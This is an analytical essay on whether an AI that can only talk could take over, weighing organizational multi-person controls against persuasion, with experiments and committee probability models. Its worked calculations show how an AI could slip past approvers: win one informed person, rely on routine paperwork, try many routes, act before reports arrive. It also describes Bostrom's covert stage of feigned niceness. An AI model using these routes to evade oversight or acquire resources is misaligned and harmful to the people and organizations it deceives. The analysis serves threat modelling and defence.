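# Why persuading individuals may not move organizations with multi-person controls

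## The argument for takeover by persuasion and the objection from organizations

In a persuasion-only takeover, an AI system gains decisive power, enough that the rest of humanity could no longer stop it, by talking to people. The AI starts with no money, weapons, hacking tools or means of threatening anyone, and it persuades people, usually through text, to give it whatever it lacks. Writers on AI risk take the scenario seriously partly because it requires so little at the start. Nearly every useful AI system talks to people, and forbidding this as a precaution would rule out most of its uses.

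Most of the world's money, computing power and hardware belongs to companies, banks and governments, whose employees can rarely release it alone. An AI attempting takeover by persuasion might completely win over a treasury clerk and gain nothing, because a colleague must also sign off on the clerk's payments. How worrying this scenario is depends a good deal on whether organizations in general have such controls or only well-run companies do.

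A *multi-person control* is any rule that requires more than one person for an action to go through, and an *approver* is a person whose agreement such a rule requires. The *required consents* for a step are all the people who must agree to it, including those who process an ordinary-looking request without knowing what the step is for. A *route* is a set of people whose combined consent is enough to obtain a resource. A company may have many routes to the same money, and an AI needs only one. Approvers are *independent* when one person's mistake does not make the next person's mistake more likely. *Collusion* is knowing cooperation between people whom a control expects to check one another.

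An AI may not have to persuade everyone whose consent it needs, because a request from someone it has persuaded can look ordinary to everyone else. If an AI convinces a manager to file a purchase order, the accounts department receives the order as paperwork, and nobody there hears the AI's argument.

### Social manipulation as a first step

The best-known source for the idea is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its sixth chapter describes six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world. One is social manipulation, which *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, says would be useful for "escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging desired courses of action". The other five are intelligence amplification (an AI's improvement of its own intelligence), strategizing, hacking, technology research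 and economic productivity. The AI would use hacking to steal hardware and money, economic productivity to earn money, and technology research to develop weapons and surveillance.

Social manipulation could in principle substitute for most of an AI's other skills. Every bank account, data centre and laboratory has a person who can open it, so an AI with only this skill could try to make up for the ones it lacks by persuading engineers to improve it, investors to fund it and administrators to give it access. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* applied this argument to intelligence amplification, suggesting that social manipulation at superpower level could get human AI researchers to help, and might therefore be enough for "takeoff", a rapid climb in the AI's abilities.

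Bostrom's own takeover story combines persuasion with five other skills. In the reading group's summary, researchers first build a "seed" AI that gets steadily better at improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps gains whichever superpowers it still lacked. In the covert stage that follows, it forms a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to. It uses persuasion and the other five skills in this stage, and acts openly only afterward. Taking away the other five makes the AI's task much harder, but isolates what talk can achieve. If talk alone is enough, securing computers and bank accounts against intruders leaves the main danger in place.

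Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. For persuasion, this standard is relative to other persuaders and doesn't specify how often the persuasion works. An AI could out-argue all the lobbyists, salesmen and preachers on Earth combined and still fail with nine finance directors out of ten, if argument rarely gets finance directors to release money. One can stipulate an AI that succeeds with practically everyone, but that assumes the conclusion and leaves unanswered the interesting question of how far above human persuasion an AI would have to be before organizational controls stopped mattering.

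### One gatekeeper

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to demonstrate that a single person might offer little resistance to a persuasive AI. He was responding to a proposal to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware with one communication channel to its programmers, who would let it out once they felt sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought the AI would talk its way out. He offered a game to anyone who replied that they could always say no. He would play the AI, the doubter would play the "gatekeeper", and they would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't let the AI out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, and $20 in the second, against David McFadzean that July. Yudkowsky won both, and later won one of three further games for higher stakes.

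After the second game he wrote down rules. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither side reveals what was said, so outsiders learn only the result. The game has kept this form. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later game with the same two-hour text conversation, which the AI player wins if the gatekeeper types that they are releasing the AI.

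The important rule for organizations is that Yudkowsky gives a single gatekeeper sole power over the decision, meaning both the recognized right and the physical ability to release the AI. The gatekeeper may make the AI answer "advice" from imagined friends, but may not consult real ones or bring in a simulated committee. Yudkowsky chose this setup because he was answering people who claimed that they personally could not be persuaded, and a committee would have made the answer less clear. He did list committee versions for others to try. In one, every member can physically free the AI, but they have the right to do so only in unison. The AI can speak secretly with any member, who can report the conversation to the rest. This resembles a payments team in which each person can use the system but none has authority alone. Yudkowsky said he had no time to run this version, and he called the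 results he did have "strictly anecdotal evidence".

So the game is decent evidence that a confident person can be wrong about their own resistance to persuasion, at least with $10 or $20 at stake, but it is not evidence about groups. One player later objected that nobody serious about security would set up the box Yudkowsky's way. Anyone who thought the AI was dangerous and persuasive would at least put several people in the room for every conversation, require a good number of people to agree before any release, vet people beforehand, and relieve anyone who showed signs of being persuaded. Another player compared this to adding half an inch to a five-inch fence, because an AI that sees a human being as a mechanism of brain areas will see a committee as several connected copies of that mechanism. The first player agreed that such an AI would probably get out anyway, but thought the comparison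 understated the added difficulty by orders of magnitude.

A third player asked whether any evidence shows that groups are harder to persuade than individuals, and gave four reasons to doubt it. The AI might be better at group dynamics than at persuading someone alone. Each added person brings new weaknesses. If the best candidate would otherwise have held the job alone, each added person also lowers the average quality. Finally, the AI could start with the most pliable member and enlist that person against the others. The first player replied by citing real security practice but gave no figures.

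The points on the list vary in strength. Lower average quality matters a lot if the AI needs only one member's approval. If all the members must agree, the AI has to persuade even the most stubborn one, and a pliable colleague helps only by becoming its advocate, which is a real possibility but slower and more visible. In the disagreement over the fence, the two sides were mostly assuming AIs with different powers of persuasion. Requiring a second person adds almost no protection against an AI that succeeds with nearly everybody, but a great deal against one that succeeds with one person in ten.

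### The objection in four premises

Laid out as an argument, the objection from organizations goes like this:

1. The resources that would make an AI's power decisive, chiefly money, computing power and hardware, sit in organizations.
2. Organizations release such resources in large amounts only when several people consent.
3. Several people are much harder to sway than one.
4. The AI has no way round those people, such as a target where one person's word is enough.

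If all four hold, an AI that can only talk will seldom obtain decisive resources, however well it does with any one listener.

The first two premises are claims about how banks, armies, cloud-computing companies and purchasing departments work. The sections on dual authorization (two people must approve the same action), chains of command, customer checks and procurement rules test these claims one control at a time. The third premise rests partly on arithmetic, which the next section works out. It also depends on whether approvers judge independently, the subject of another section, because approvers who all rely on one trusted adviser may not count as separate approvers. One reply to the fourth premise is that an AI could target the few leaders who need nobody's permission, and the section on targets without a second approver examines it. Audits happen after a persuaded employee has already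 moved something, so the section on audits considers how long the AI could keep what it got.

### Capability and power

The objection is one case of a wider doubt about whether being clever makes anyone powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this doubt central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think "intelligence" is the wrong thing to focus on and split it into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their account, humans lose control in two steps. Growing capability gives an AI more and more power, and then that power escapes human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they work on making a powerful AI's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that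 capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, and they instead want to keep capability from turning into power. The tools they propose are fairly ordinary, such as audits, monitoring and rules that give each party only the access its task requires.

A second signature is a control of this type. It makes money harder to obtain through persuasion without making the AI any less persuasive. But Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason not to rely too heavily on signatures. They expect that if a human must review and approve every action of an AI system, the human will end up approving actions without really checking them, or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor.

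*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom starts by observing that a modest increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might have no more control over us than an elephant has over mice.

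Other critics of takeover scenarios ask how an AI would keep human followers. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler raised armies through presence, oratory and a record of victories rather than intelligence, they argue, and an AI on a screen has none of these. It could hire a human front man, but then it would depend on his loyalty. Governments could also freeze its accounts and stop its transfers. Even if it held territory, it would face blockade and sanctions, as heads of state with armies do. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* had a similar argument about a trading AI that accumulates trillions. One predicted that the world would shut its stock markets, or require buyers to appear in person and sign on paper, before it let a single actor dominate them.

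The argument about frozen accounts depends on detection, because it works only once somebody has noticed whose money it is, and in takeover scenarios the AI's human allies usually hold its property in their own names. The argument about presence looks weaker than it used to, given how people respond to AI systems in experiments, though enjoying a ten-minute chat with an AI is very different from pledging loyalty to it. I think the critics have clearly shown that anyone who says an AI would recruit thousands of people needs to explain how it would learn to manage them and what would keep them obedient.

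### What experiments show about single people

Current AI systems are more persuasive than the best humans researchers have matched against them in text conversations with one person about a political opinion. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the opinion experiments, each participant rated a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for the stance, and then rated it again. A typical chat in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that had chatted with a bot about something non-political.

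Besides random laypeople, the researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They recruited the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

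| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. A tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

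The AI's lead over the coached debaters finally fell to zero when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. It normally sent about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. That number predicted persuasive effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. For an organization, the effect of the restriction may be the most useful result in the paper. An approver who reads a request on a one-page form is in something like the restricted condition, unlike one who consults an AI assistant in long chats all day.

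Changing an opinion costs nothing, so the same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

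In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion chats, the AI's effect among those who responded had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation study, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. This fading would matter little to an AI that needs only one person's approval on the same day, but it matters for any plan that needs the same people to stay convinced throughout a longer approval process.

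The AI lead is fairly new. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 Americans. On tuition fees for illegal immigrants, a chat raised support by about 20 percentage points and an advertisement by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older model, had found no significant difference. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, since a seven-turn conversation gets more of a person's attention than a 30- to 60-second video, and Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards.

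An employee who works with an AI system will talk to it many times, and the evidence on repeated persuasion gives the objection more support. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz that rewarded correct answers, while a chat partner pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer on each question. The partner was either a human offered a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Participants chose the answer Claude pushed 67.5 percent of the time and the answer the humans pushed 59.9 percent of the time. When the pushed answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. But Claude's success rate, which began about 13 points above the humans', fell by roughly one point with each question, while the humans' rate held steady. The decline was clear only where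 Claude argued for wrong answers. After a participant had stayed highly confident of the right answer while Claude pushed the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time instead of 72.6.

People can evidently learn to distrust an AI that repeatedly misleads them, but these figures are not evidence that they would learn to distrust one that gives good advice for a year and bad advice once.

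Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The evidence above does not refute this, mostly because nobody has tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that earlier tests asked subjects only to state a belief or, at most, to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. The same objection applies to the Save the Children experiment, with its £1 bonus. The quiz comes closer to a test because a wrong answer cost the participant money, but participants believed they were choosing the right answer, and the humans whom Claude beat had no training in persuasion. The prediction is also somewhat imprecise, because Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they do not know how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as patience. If the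 AI's edge over expert humans comes from typing more and faster, then whether the prediction holds depends largely on that allowance.

A participant who changes an opinion or gives 20 pence more to a children's charity breaks no employer's rules. An employee who releases company funds without authority breaks a promise, risks their job and deceives colleagues, using somebody else's property and knowing that other people will look at the records. That should make approvers harder to persuade than survey participants. But a real attempt could run for months, where the experiments ran for minutes, and could present the release as proper, so that the employee never feels asked to break a rule. The experimental percentages could therefore be too high or too low for approvers.

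Researchers are unlikely to test whether an AI can talk an organization's staff into causing serious harm, because the test itself could cause that harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind project, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. They gave a model covert goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health, then asked participants to make commitments, including financial ones. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, by amounts that varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. The researchers deliberately kept the harm small because they regard real harm to human subjects as indefensible. That principle also rules out an experiment in which an AI talks a bank's staff into emptying its accounts.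 It would not rule out a harmless test on groups, but all four teams tested people one at a time. No participant needed a colleague's agreement before their opinion, quiz answer or donation counted.

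## How the number of required consents changes the odds

Persuading someone can mean winning them over to a cause, as when an engineer gives an AI extra computing time because she now believes it deserves more freedom. It can mean deceiving them about a fact, as when a finance director pays a false invoice because he thinks the company owes the money. It can also mean getting them to process a request that looks ordinary, as when an accounts clerk passes the same invoice among two hundred others that week, perhaps without forming any belief about it.

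These approaches probably work at very different rates, and they also differ in what a person who refuses could report. Someone who declines to join a cause knows that an AI is recruiting. A finance director who calls the supplier and learns that the debt doesn't exist knows that somebody lied. A clerk who returns an invoice because it has no order number knows only that the number was missing.

Suppose a company needs five consents to buy servers. An engineer requests them, her manager approves the request, a buyer places the order, a clerk matches the invoice to the order, and someone in the treasury releases the payment. Only the engineer has to know what the servers are really for, because the other four see what looks like a routine request. If, for illustration, the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning over the engineer and each of the others consents to routine-looking requests 95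 percent of the time, all five consent about 24 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.95⁴). If the AI had to win over all five, at 30 percent each, it would succeed only 0.24 percent of the time, about a hundred times less often. If it can deceive the engineer too, the purchase goes through without any of the five knowing its purpose.

### Independent approvers

In the simplest model, each of *n* people agrees independently with probability *p*, so the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. The probabilities here, like those in the server purchase example, are illustrative.

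If the AI's chance of persuading each person, *p*, is 0.3, it succeeds 30 percent of the time when one person must consent and 2.7 percent of the time when three must. If *p* is 0.9, it succeeds 73 percent of the time with three people and 35 percent with ten. An organization would need 35 approvers to keep this more persuasive AI's odds as low as 2.7 percent. The objection from organizations therefore depends on *p* being well below 1.

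What counts in this formula is how many people must say yes, which may be fewer than the number in the room. Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for a committee of *n* people in which at least *k* must approve:

chance of approval = the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *pʲ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. If *k* equals *n*, the sum is *pⁿ*. If three out of three must approve and *p* is 0.3, the chance is 2.7 percent. If three out of five must approve, it is 16 percent, because the AI can fail to persuade two people and still get three approvals. A company that names two deputies to sign when the usual three approvers are away has moved from the first rule to the second, perhaps without realizing that this weakens the control.

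The model also treats *p* as fixed, but there is evidence that people agree more readily when more of them must agree. *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure*, by Piezunka and Schilke, describes how the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson was missing promising investments and changed its rule so that one partner's yes was enough. The partners responded by voting yes much less often. In the paper's experiment, participants who played partners in such a firm were likewise more willing to vote yes on a startup when more yes votes were required. When several votes are required, each voter can hope that somebody else will catch a mistake, so they worry less about being wrong than someone whose vote alone commits the money.

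If being one of three approvers raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.4, the AI's chance more than doubles, from 2.7 to 6.4 percent, but it is still far below the 30 percent chance with one approver. The extra approvers would become useless only if *p* rose to about 0.67. The participants in the experiment were judging investments, with no rule to break and nobody trying to deceive them, so the size of the effect on a payments team could be quite different.

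### Shared mistakes

Approvers who rely on the same forecast, or the same trusted colleague, can all make the same mistake. Suppose that in 20 percent of attempts all three approvers share a false premise, so they all agree 30 percent of the time and all refuse otherwise. In the other 80 percent, they decide independently, each with a 30 percent chance of agreeing. The AI's chance of getting all three consents is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 8.2 percent, roughly three times the 2.7 percent it would have if they always decided independently.

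The shared premise also limits how far adding approvers can lower the total. It contributes 6 percentage points by itself, so if every new approver shares the premise, the total can't fall below 6 percent no matter how many the company adds.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat the same problem with a smoother model. Each approver's judgment combines a component shared by all the approvers with one of their own. The correlation between two approvers' judgments runs from 0, where they share nothing, to 1, where they are effectively one person. Li and Hai prove that when everyone must approve, any correlation above 0 raises a bad proposal's chance of passing above *pⁿ*, and that this chance approaches *p* as the correlation nears 1.

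They also measured the correlation, though among AI judges. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on questions with known answers, such as whether a program was correct or whether some evidence supported a claim. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation on bad cases was about 0.6, for the pairs where they could estimate it. In their model, a correlation of 0.6 means that three approvers with *p* at 0.3 all agree about 12 percent of the time. Five all agree nearly 8 percent of the time, compared with 0.24 percent for five independent approvers. Repeated runs of the same model were almost perfectly correlated, so asking one model three times is roughly equivalent to having one approver.

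Human approvers may share more or fewer mistakes than language models do, but the result holds for any positive correlation between their mistakes. Li and Hai show that if approvers' mistakes are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a vote with some dissent.

### Many routes to the same thing

The examples so far give the AI one attempt at one set of people. It may have many, since if one company won't sell it computing time, it can try that company's competitors. With *m* independent routes of *n* people each, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᵐ. If each three-person route has a 2.7 percent chance, twenty independent routes give the AI about a 42 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and a hundred give it about 94 percent. If the shared premise from the previous example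 is present in 20 percent of attempts on each route, twenty routes give it an 82 percent chance.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the same formula for several separate chains of approval, any one of which can accept a project. The paper loosely compares this arrangement to a market economy and observes that, with enough chains, at least one is practically certain to accept any project, good or bad. This helps inventors with unfashionable ideas, but it also means that careful approval at one firm does little to protect the world if an AI can take the same request to another.

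Having twenty routes helps the AI less if the same people sit on them. If one finance director must sign on every route, and a director who refuses once refuses every time, the AI's overall chance can't exceed its 30 percent chance with that director, and works out at about 25 percent. The AI does better when people within a route make the same mistakes, but worse when different routes depend on the same person.

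### What happens when someone reports a refusal

In the model so far, no one reports a refusal, so an AI can be turned down on nineteen routes and still succeed on the twentieth. Such silence is hard to believe if the AI is asking for something alarming. Suppose instead that people report half of all refusals and that one report ends the whole campaign. The AI tries the routes one at a time and leaves each one at the first refusal.

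Each three-person route then succeeds with probability 0.027, fails and produces a report with probability 0.4865 (half of 0.973), or fails without a report with probability 0.4865. In the last case, the AI tries the next route. The chance that a success comes before the first report is 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.4865), or about 5 percent. This formula assumes unlimited routes, but twenty give almost the same answer because a report nearly always comes within the first few.

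These are the AI's chances with *p* at 0.3 for other headcounts:

| Required consents per route | One route | 20 routes, no reports | 20 routes, people report half of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.9% | 46% |
| 2 | 9% | 85% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 42% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 0.5% |

Reporting cuts the AI's chance of success from 42 percent to about 5 percent when it has 20 routes that each need three approvers. Without reporting, each route would need two more approvers to give the same protection. Unlike reporting, extra approvers protect less as the AI finds more routes. With 100 routes and no reporting, even five approvers per route leave the AI a 22 percent chance, while three approvers who report half of their refusals still hold it to 5 percent. The chance of being reported can therefore matter more than the number of approvers, although the table shows that the number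 matters too.

Reporting limits the AI's chance of success even when people report fewer than half of refusals. If they report a quarter, its chance over twenty routes that each need three people's consent is about 10 percent, and if they report a tenth, it is about 20 percent. The section on audits covers how often employees report misconduct in practice.

Much of this result comes from the assumption that one report ends all of the AI's attempts. That requires the report to reach somebody who believes it, connects it to the AI and can stop the AI's approaches to every other organization. If a report only makes one company more careful, the AI can still approach the others, and its chance goes most of the way back to 42 percent. The actual chance is probably somewhere in between and depends on whether companies tell one another about such approaches.

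The result also assumes that people who refuse know what they have refused. In the server purchase, only the engineer does. Suppose the AI tries the same purchase at twenty companies, engineers report half of their refusals, and the other four employees never report anything because they see only paperwork. The AI then succeeds about 41 percent of the time, even though it needs five consents. It succeeded 5 percent of the time when it needed consent from three people who all understood the request. I think the number of informed people is the figure most worth asking an organization about, but it is harder to find than the number of signatures because no rulebook lists it.

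The AI's chance of success also depends on timing. The AI in the model waits for each answer before it moves on. If it worked on all twenty routes at once and finished before anyone read a report, its chance would return to 42 percent. If all three approvers on a route received the request together and each could report it, the chance would fall from about 5 percent to 3.6 percent, because more people would see the request before the AI gave up on that route. Reporting does little against an AI that people rarely refuse. With *p* at 0.9, three approvers per route and half of refusals reported, the AI still succeeds 84 percent of the time.

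### What another approver costs

All these calculations favor adding approvers because they count only the AI's requests. An organization's approvers spend nearly all their time on honest requests, and they reject some of those too. Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways for fallible people to approve projects: a *hierarchy*, where all of them must approve, and a *polyarchy*, where any one of them can. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

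To see the size of the trade-off, suppose each approver passes 90 percent of honest requests and 30 percent of the AI's, and that they judge independently:

| Arrangement | Honest requests approved | AI's requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 30% |
| Two people, either may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Two people, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Three people, all must approve | 73% | 2.7% |
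| Two pairs, both members of either pair must approve | 96% | 17% |

Ten approvers who must all agree would stop the AI almost completely but also reject two-thirds of the company's honest business. The pairs in the last row do better than a single person on both counts, and Sah and Stiglitz show that an organization could in principle screen perfectly by stacking such arrangements in enough layers. The cost of all the people prevents this. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of joint human-machine decisions, draws the same lesson from later work on these intermediate structures, which improve the trade-off by consulting more decision makers.

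*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test of the theory, on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into those whose managers had to agree on a purchase, those where any manager could buy alone, and those with one manager. Funds where any manager could buy alone bought about 26 new stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds that required agreement. As the theory predicts, the funds that didn't require agreement missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones.

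The objection from organizations depends on a slightly different comparison, between one person deciding alone and several who must all agree, and Csaszar's evidence on this is weaker. Funds with one manager bought about 15 stocks a quarter, nearly the same number as funds that required agreement. Their errors fell between those of the other two groups, but the difference from the funds that required agreement was too small to be statistically reliable. This result may not apply to second signatures in general, because picking stocks is so close to guesswork that a second opinion adds little.

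Csaszar also found that structure made no detectable difference to which stocks the funds sold. Fund managers told him that they think hard about buying, but that selling is semi-automatic and often follows preset orders or tax considerations. Approvers who handle an AI's request as routine paperwork are in much the same position as a manager selling a stock, and requiring several of them to agree can't do much if none of them is really making a decision.

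According to Sah and Stiglitz, an organization should require both reviewers to approve a request if it would reject the request when they disagreed, and let either one approve it if it would go ahead despite the disagreement. With the approval rates in the table, and one request in a thousand coming from the AI, requiring both is better only if a bad approval costs more than about 430 times what an honest one earns. A fraudulent transfer of the company's reserves easily exceeds that threshold, but an unnecessary box of printer paper does not. A company that weighs these costs will therefore keep its strictest approvals for its largest transactions and leave many small ones to a single person.

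Requiring more consents also causes delay, which the basic theory leaves out. Passing a request up a chain takes less labor than sending it to a committee, because the people at the top see only what those below them have approved. With *p* at 0.3, an AI's request reaches an average of 1.4 people in a three-person chain, while all three members of a committee would read it. But people who never see the request can't report it, so the chain loses some of the protection that reporting provides.

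The theory also requires that approvers be more likely to pass a good request than a bad one. That assumption is safe for clumsy fraud but less safe for an AI that writes better requests than the staff do. If each approver passes 95 percent of the AI's requests and 90 percent of the honest ones, each added approver removes a larger share of the honest requests than of the AI's. Three approvers would pass 86 percent of the AI's requests and 73 percent of the honest ones, and ten would pass 60 percent and 35 percent.

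## Dual authorization and separation of duties

An organization can require a second person's consent through dual authorization and separation of duties. The usual definitions of both come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Dual authorization* means that an action goes ahead only if two authorized people approve it. *Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no one person performs all its steps. NIST expects an organization to write down which duties it must keep apart and to set its employees' access rights to match.

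*After-the-fact review* means checking the records of completed actions for anything improper or unusual. It doesn't increase the number of people who must consent to an action, such as a payment, because the reviewer can object only after the action is complete.

### One payment from request to release

Suppose a manufacturer buys £400,000 of cooling equipment from a new supplier. A plant engineer requests it, and a buyer chooses the supplier and places the order. A records clerk enters the supplier's bank details. The warehouse confirms that the equipment has arrived, and an accounts clerk compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's receipt. One treasury officer then enters the payment in the bank's system, and a second releases it. A month later, an internal auditor picks the payment from a list and reviews the paperwork.

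Separation of duties covers the steps before a payment reaches the treasury. Each person does a different job and knows something the others don't. For example, a warehouse worker knows whether a crate arrived but has never seen the bank details. Dual authorization covers only the last step, where two people each decide whether to approve the same payment. An auditor reviews the payment afterward.

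These controls work quite well against a lone insider. If the buyer invents a supplier and bills the company for nonexistent equipment, the warehouse won't confirm delivery. A treasury officer can't pay herself unless her colleague releases the payment. The auditor can't prevent either theft, but a buyer who expects an audit may decide not to try.

It is harder to protect against the deception of a single clerk. Suppose somebody posing as the supplier writes to the records clerk with a new account number, and the clerk updates the file. The company did order the equipment, the crate arrived and the invoice matches, so nobody further along has a reason to object. Both treasury officers see a payment to the account in the company's own records. The second officer helps only if she checks the account number against another source, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from the original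 contract.

Honest errors are the easiest to catch, because nobody is trying to make them look right. If the first treasury officer types £4,000,000 by mistake, the second will probably notice if she checks the screen against the invoice.

Even when seven people handle a payment before it leaves the company, a thief may need to win over only one of them. A dishonest treasury officer needs one colleague's consent. Someone posing as a supplier has to deceive one clerk, and the other employees then send the payment through by doing their jobs correctly.

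The rules also leave organizations a good deal of choice about when to require a second person. NIST lists dual authorization as an enhancement to a more basic control, and each organization decides which actions it covers. NIST also warns them to consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when public safety requires an immediate response. A separate enhancement lets designated staff override access controls in an emergency, such as a threat to life or to the organization's critical work, as long as the system records it. Under the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties*, a guideline for state agencies, an agency where one person fills every role should compensate with measures such as closer vetting and auditing. Each of these exceptions allows an action to go ahead with fewer people's consent, though it usually leaves a record.

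Some of NIST's rules protect the controls themselves. People who administer access rights should not also administer the audit system, and an organization can require two people to approve the deletion of audit records. Without rules like these, an administrator could give both treasury roles to one person and then erase the evidence.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

In Europe, people often call the requirement for two approvers the *four-eyes principle*. The Missouri Office of Administration states the underlying assumption that "malicious collusion between two or more authorized individuals is much less likely" than misconduct by one person. Economists have tested this assumption with bribery games, and the results are less reassuring than one might expect.

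Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people at the University of Munich play a bribery game for real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe or keep it, and an official who kept it then chose whether to return the favour. Doing so cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The same players stayed together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

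Officials decided either alone or in pairs. When a pair disagreed, they saw each other's choices and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to chat. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto the dishonest one.

Officials who decided alone completed corrupt deals in 25 percent of cases. Pairs completed them in 47 percent of cases when each official received a full bribe, and in 42 percent when the two had to split one. If two officials decided independently and each agreed a quarter of the time, both would agree in only about 6 percent of cases, or somewhat more if both found large bribes tempting.

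Schikora's records of the officials' first choices help to explain the gap. Among pairs who received full bribes, both officials initially favoured the corrupt deal in about 24 percent of cases, and they disagreed in another 32 percent. This implies that each official initially favoured the deal about 40 percent of the time, well above the rate for officials who decided alone. That fits Piezunka and Schilke's finding that people say yes more readily when others must also agree. When these pairs disagreed at first, 73 percent of cases still ended in a corrupt deal, even though the objecting official could have blocked it by doing nothing. Among pairs who split the bribe, the figure was 53 percent.

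Schikora also sorted 132 statements from the officials' chats. More than half were about how to profit from the relationship with the briber, and about one in eight mentioned the harm to outsiders. When someone raised the harm, an argument for keeping the deal going usually followed in the same chat, and 82 percent of those exchanges ended in a corrupt deal.

The design of the game probably accounts for part of the result. In a single round, a selfish official does best by keeping the bribe and giving nothing in return, which also spares the outsiders most of the harm. Returning the favour benefits the official only over many rounds, because it encourages the briber to keep paying, and pairs seem to have understood this better than individuals did. Schikora estimates that a bribe of 2 units succeeds 15 percent of the time with one official and 9 percent with a pair, while a bribe of 8 units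 succeeds 56 percent of the time with one official and 72 percent with a pair. An employee who steals from her company in a single transfer has no such relationship to maintain, so a second person's foresight would help her less. The sample was also fairly small, with 28 pairs of officials.

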